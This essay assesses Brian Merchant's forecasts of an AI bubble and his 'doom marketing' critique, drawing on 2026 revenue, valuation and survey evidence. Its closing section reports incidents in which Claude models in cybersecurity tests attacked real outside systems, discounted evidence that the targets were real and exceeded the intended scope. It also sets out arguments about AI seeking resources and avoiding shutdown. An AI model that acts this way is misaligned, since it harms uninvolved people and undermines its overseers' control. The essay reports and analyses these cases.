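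Revenue has grown much faster than the requirement. Anthropic's latest reported run-rate revenue is $81 billion, as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) cites reports of about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November.

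| Billions of dollars | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed to pay for one year's investment | 600 | 1,500 |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue | 3.4 | about 50 |
| Anthropic, annualized revenue | 0.85 (forecast for year-end) | about 81 |
| Revenue needed ÷ the two companies' revenue | about 140 | about 11 |

The shortfall shrank greatly as a ratio but more than doubled in dollars, from just under $600 billion to almost $1.4 trillion. Few people expected this much revenue. Benjamin Todd, a writer who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, counted $100 billion of combined annualized revenue at the two companies by July. Superforecasters, who have strong track records of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

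The investor Tunguz uses a method that makes the revenue target look much closer. He spreads $431 billion of investment over five years, for $86 billion a year in depreciation, and adds $22 billion a year in interest at 5%. If 60% of revenue is available to cover those costs, the companies need $180 billion a year in revenue. For $750 billion of investment, the same method gives about $313 billion a year, only 2.4 times what OpenAI and Anthropic now bring in.

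But that amount pays for only one year's equipment. If the companies spend $750 billion every year for five years, they will have to cover five years' equipment at once, which takes almost $1.6 trillion a year, close to Cahn's number. The two methods differ mainly in when the money has to come in.

Both estimates are rough. Cahn thinks the Nvidia-based one will increasingly understate the requirement, because memory prices have soared and more data centres use other companies' chips. On the other hand, some of the new capacity improves search and advertising, and those earnings aren't counted as AI revenue.

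Merchant cites the calculation as a reason to think generative AI may not be worth the investment. Cahn drew the narrower conclusion that investors would suffer most, because he expected the price of computing to fall and chips to lose value quickly as better ones appeared. He still expected AI to create a huge amount of economic value, and he thought cheap computing would benefit people starting companies. In the 2026 update he says AI coding has opened a clearer path to earning the money back. That fits Merchant's claim that the business depends on selling labour savings to companies, although in 2024 Merchant expected that labour to be mostly creative.

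### Have the customers left?

In his July 2026 conversation with Bateman, Merchant suggested that corporate enthusiasm for AI may be breaking. Some survey evidence suggests that it should be. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. In the revised version, 69% of firms actively use AI, but nine in ten executives report that it had no impact on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. More than two thirds of the executives use AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

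The executives expect more from AI over the next three years. In the paper's first version, Yotzov and colleagues report forecasts that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. The American economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so a 1.4% productivity gain across all of it would be worth around $430 billion a year. Customers will not knowingly pay more for AI than they gain from it, so if the executives are right, American business alone could not support spending on Cahn's scale. Supporting it would take a similar gain across most of the world economy, with nearly all of that gain going to AI suppliers.

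So something close to Merchant's condition held in early 2026, when most firms had little to show for AI, but the mass dismissal did not follow. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. OpenAI's revenue also grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, just after Merchant's remark.

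Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). These customers can cut back quickly, which makes the revenue fragile, but it also makes the growth better evidence of demand than annual subscriptions would be. Some firms may be buying out of fear of missing out, but that explanation becomes less plausible as their bills grow.

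The survey and the sales figures can both be right if a minority of firms, especially software companies, account for most of the spending. The survey also came out in February, before most of Anthropic's growth, so a repeat survey might well find more firms reporting an effect.

The best recent evidence for Merchant's argument is OpenAI's stalled revenue in the autumn. Its annualized revenue of $50 billion hardly moved in October and November and is about 20% below the company's internal target. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) adds that OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Even the $50 billion is partly an estimate. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that it combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use the products.

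However, OpenAI is an unreliable guide to the whole market. Reports blame the stall partly on GPT-6.2, a model that several early testers disliked, and rivals were gaining customers at the time. Huxiu puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's. ChatGPT also passed 100 million paying users in early December. These facts suggest that OpenAI is struggling to earn more from each user and that businesses are switching suppliers rather than giving up on AI.

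### Share prices and debt

In an October 2025 essay for Wired, Merchant used a test for bubbles from the business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch. Its criteria are uncertainty, companies that depend entirely on the new technology, inexperienced investors and a compelling story.

AI looks like a bubble by this test. OpenAI could not predict its own revenue a few months ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, have no older business to fall back on. AGI is about as compelling as a story can get. Inexperienced investors used to be the weakest match, because venture capitalists and large technology companies put up most of the early money, but since November anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic shares.

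The test identifies conditions in which bubbles tend to form. It does not compare prices with earnings, and an investment can meet all four conditions and still pay off.

Landymore reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share sale at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. On 4 December the shares stood 45% above the sale price, which valued the company at roughly $2.2 trillion, or 27 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable costs, was 15% in the third quarter. At that margin, a year's revenue would yield about $12 billion of adjusted operating profit, so investors are paying around $180 for each dollar of annual profit.

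To bring that down to a more ordinary $20 or so, Anthropic would need about five times the revenue and a margin of 25%. Its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so this could happen, but growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic warned in its own filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

Anthropic is also still losing money. After an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it bought expensive computing power at short notice. In *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, Phillips (2026) writes that shareholders will now watch for progress towards a business that doesn't need constant new capital. They may have to wait, because Anthropic has made $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly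 all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year, more than its annualized revenue today.

OpenAI's position is worse. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. But Forlini also reports that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at this year's rate.

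How far a crash would spread depends on who has borrowed. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* distinguishes a bubble in shares, which mostly hurts shareholders, from a bubble in credit, which can set off a chain of defaults through the financial system. Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that data-centre construction had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they now spend more than their operations bring in. Both can afford this for a while, but the change makes Merchant's warning about damage beyond Silicon Valley more plausible than it was in 2024.

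AI could be valuable even if the boom is a bubble. Thompson cites the economist Carlota Perez, who found that general-purpose technologies, such as canals, railways and the early internet, tend to produce bubbles before they transform the economy. A crash also wouldn't do much to help the workers in Merchant's newsletter. If Cahn is right that a crash would make computing cheaper, a subtitling agency could keep using machine drafts and pay less for them.

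### What would count as the forecasts coming true

Merchant tied the mass dismissal to the end of trial periods. The dismissal hasn't started, though on the most natural reading it should have by now, because firms that began trials in 2023 or 2024 have had plenty of time to finish them.

A later version of the prediction could still come true. The clearest sign would be that both the share of firms using AI and the amount they use, counted across all suppliers, fell for a year or more. Spending alone could mislead, because prices are falling and companies can switch to cheaper models. If customers used twice as much AI at a quarter of the price, revenue would halve, which would be terrible for investors but wouldn't mean customers had dismissed the technology.

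The bubble forecast should be tested against later earnings, since share prices can fall by half and recover. It would be right if AI companies lost most of their value, cut back on building, and never earned enough to justify their 2026 prices. It would be wrong if revenue grew enough to cover the cost of the equipment and a reasonable profit. Merchant set no deadline, but the end of 2031 would be a sensible one. If chips last five years, as Tunguz assumes, those bought in 2026 will have brought in most of their lifetime revenue by then, and it should be possible to see how much of Cahn's $1.5 trillion has come in.

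## Does extinction talk serve the companies and hide other harms?

Merchant thinks AI companies win money and customers with a frightening story as well as a hopeful one. The frightening story is about existential risk, or x-risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, such as civilization collapsing and never recovering. He calls warnings about this risk "doom marketing" when they advertise a product's power.

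### The March 2023 column

Merchant made the case in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?*, a column from the week in which Elon Musk and hundreds of AI researchers called for a pause in AI development. Sam Altman had said he was "a little bit scared" of what OpenAI was building. Merchant asked why an executive would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him. His answer runs roughly like this:

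1. A warning that a product could remake or end the world implies that the product is extremely powerful.
2. People want to try something that powerful, so the warning brings in users.
3. It also frightens managers, who don't want competitors to automate before they do. OpenAI's long-term income depends on selling to their companies.
4. OpenAI releases the product to everybody anyway, which people who sincerely feared it would not do.
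5. Meanwhile, talk of an all-powerful AGI obscures nearer harms, such as biased results, misinformation, the use of artists' work without permission and the devaluing of creative jobs.

Step 3 comes from the historian David Noble, who studied the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s. In Merchant's summary, Noble found that managers bought machines largely out of fear of missing out, whether or not the machines proved useful.

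Noble's history, though, is about fear of competitors, not fear of extinction. A manager who believes that AI may kill everyone has no obvious reason to buy a licence for it. The warning helps sales only if the manager concludes that the software is powerful and ignores the danger. That may well happen, but Merchant gives no example of a company that bought AI for this reason. He also treats as marketing OpenAI's estimate that about 19% of jobs could have at least half their tasks exposed to language models. That estimate fits Noble's pattern much better.

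Step 4 is weaker than it looks. Altman defended early release by saying that it lets OpenAI make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low". Merchant replied that this means trusting a company with a revenue target of $1 billion for the following year. But a company can really fear a technology and still build it because it expects its rivals to build it anyway, though that may be a bad reason.

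Merchant told Hendrix that he didn't know whether the strategy was fully conscious. He described a feedback loop in which each apocalyptic statement brought another round of news coverage. He thought OpenAI's staff might be acting recklessly, but not necessarily maliciously.

### Why a sales pitch can still be true

The column combines the claim that the warnings are marketing with the claim that they distract from present harms. Readers can easily conclude that the warnings are also false. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglars, but that doesn't make the danger unreal. A warning can also be sincere but mistaken, or be made cynically without distracting anyone.

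Whether the argument for extinction risk is sound doesn't depend on who makes it or on OpenAI's finances. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual version. It is hard to specify what you want a system to do. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system is likely to seek both. If it were also far better than people at planning and persuasion, they might be unable to stop it. Separately, people could cause a catastrophe by using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Critics dispute each of these steps.

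The worry is also much older than the products. *The Singularity Prophets* (Current Affairs, 2020) quotes Alan Turing's expectation that machines would at some stage "take control", and I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Many people who share the worry don't sell AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but so did the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Hinton had just left Google to speak freely.

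In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt built on Merchant's column and extended the charge to campaigners such as Tristan Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky. She argued that panic is their product and their source of income. That standard is too broad to be useful, because it would also discredit anyone paid to study a danger, as well as AI critics who live on subscriptions.

### Safety as a brand

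Some of the people most worried about extinction are among the companies' harshest critics. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first", and that it is "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose remedy for an imagined doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned of extinction for many years.

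The organization that collected the chief executives' signatures in 2023 was attacking one of their companies three years later, which is hard to describe as advertising for the industry. But the statement also supports Merchant's central point that warning about the danger has commercial value. Its signatories, who take the danger seriously, accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

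In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law for the leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage.

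The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Assessments and testing cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they would be a greater burden on a newcomer. But the waiting period would most hold back whichever company is ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. A rule can benefit established firms and still reduce a real danger, as medicine licensing does.

Hendrix made a related point in 2023. Social media executives discussed the harms they caused only when Congress made them, whereas OpenAI had published papers about its own risks, which is surely what people want from a technology company. Merchant agreed that OpenAI deserved some credit, but asked why it was becoming more secretive just as it stood to make the most money. That was a fair question at the time. But if we treat warnings as marketing and silence as a cover-up, nothing a company says can count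 in its favour. Its willingness to accept rules that cost it money is a better guide, so it matters who would bear the cost of Amodei's waiting period.

### Does extinction talk distract?

Others have made the distraction claim more strongly than Merchant did. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC the companies' message is "look over here", and not at the environmental destruction and labour exploitation. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

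Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would sound alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how serious they would be.

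The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes in those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
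| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large, and the adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. It narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. The one clear result points against distraction. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

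This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses. But Merchant's claim is at least as much about newspapers and governments, which the experiments did not examine. A person can take two dangers seriously at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a committee can hold only so many hearings, so a story about extinction may take the place of one about subtitlers' pay. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the effects on funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention as open questions.

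The evidence on politics is thinner, but so far it does not favour the distraction claim. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also think ChatGPT's success explains the surge in AI investment more simply than extinction talk does. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so Merchant might distrust their motives, but that would not make them wrong about Newsom. But a few bills can't show how lawmakers divide their time. A proper test would compare the number of news stories, hearings and research grants on present harms before and after a burst of extinction news.

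### Coxon's resignation and Merchant's new position

One such burst came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still holds shares in OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

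Coxon's post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), counts against the claim that extinction talk is marketing. He said that many executives tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. A company that used doom mainly as advertising would do the opposite. This is one former employee's account, but Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones. These statements are evidence that the fear is sincere, though they don't show that it is correct.

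Merchant responded within days in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026). He told readers that they should worry about the companies building "enormous engines of mass surveillance, extraction, and automation", and that they didn't need to worry about AI going rogue and killing everybody. But he also wrote that the idea of extinction may help fuel the movement against big tech. The next day, in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* (2026), he returned to the question behind step 4 of the column, asking why companies that believed AI could kill everyone would keep building it.

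This changes the distraction claim considerably. In 2023 Merchant thought fear of extinction hid the nearer harms and helped the companies. In 2026 he thinks the same fear may bring people into a movement against them. Both can be true, because investors may take extinction talk as a promise of power while voters take it as a threat. But then it serves the companies only with some audiences. Merchant attributes the change to the companies' greater wealth, wider knowledge of how they behave, and the physical impact of data centres. He now sees political value in a belief he considers false. That is uncomfortably close to what he accuses the companies of, although he does not encourage the belief.

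The response to Coxon gives him some support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". But majorities had already turned against data centres in February and March, half a year earlier, and that opposition probably helped the fear spread at least as much as the fear strengthened it. Lichtenberg also cautions that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, even if it is false.

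Earlier research is less encouraging for Merchant's hope. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilization. Concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health, which supports Merchant's habit of writing about work. One viral week in September does not refute the conclusion about mobilization, because a movement depends on how many people are still active a year later.

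### Do people direct what AI does?

Merchant's main reason for denying that AI will exterminate humanity is that AI systems have done harm because "people have programmed, calibrated, and directed them to", not because they have all-powerful minds of their own. He describes x-risk as the possibility that AI becomes "sentient or semi-sentient" and sets out to kill. But the argument that Swoboda and colleagues lay out requires only a very capable system, sentient or not, that pursues a goal by means nobody wanted.

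Merchant counts the 2026 hacks by AI systems among his examples of directed harm, so they are a fair test. In September, Anthropic assessed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff and an outside partner had set the models to attack a practice target without the usual safeguards. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

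Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling their surroundings a simulation. In September it revised that account, concluding that the models had tended to discount or misread evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. When researchers re-ran the model from the most serious case with clearer signs that the targets were real, it usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

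One reading is that this was corporate recklessness. Anthropic ran attack exercises without safeguards, and the instructions did not state which systems were off limits. The company took until August to find an incident from January. People made all of those choices, and Merchant is right that they should answer for them.

On the other reading, the models did something nobody intended. People directed the exercise, but nobody told the models to attack these particular organizations, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the training. A faulty connection can't explain what happened in a separate British government test, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

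Both readings can be right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the company's own security as well as the models' behaviour. "People direct it" is a good answer to who is responsible, but a poor answer to whether people can predict and control what a system will do. Merchant could stretch "direct" to cover any human decision that led to the harm, but then the claim would be true of every accident involving technology and would give no reassurance about AI.

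The incidents are also a long way from extinction. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to avoid oversight. One model stopped when it identified its target as real, although re-runs suggest that this was partly luck. As in the extinction argument, the models used harmful means to reach an assigned end, but the incidents provide no evidence that a model could prevent people from switching it off.

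METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and records. The case for recklessness would be stronger if METR found that managers had ignored warnings, or if the behaviour disappeared once companies isolated their tests and stated the limits clearly. The case for a deeper problem would be stronger if careful developers kept seeing such behaviour in ordinary use, where nobody had asked for an attack, or if models began to hide what they had done. Merchant says that people "absolutely can" stop this form of AI, and he should become less confident if a model resists shutdown outside a test. People who fear extinction should worry less if more capable models prove easier to restrain. There is already a little evidence of that. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action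 about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so nobody yet knows what they would do on a real network.
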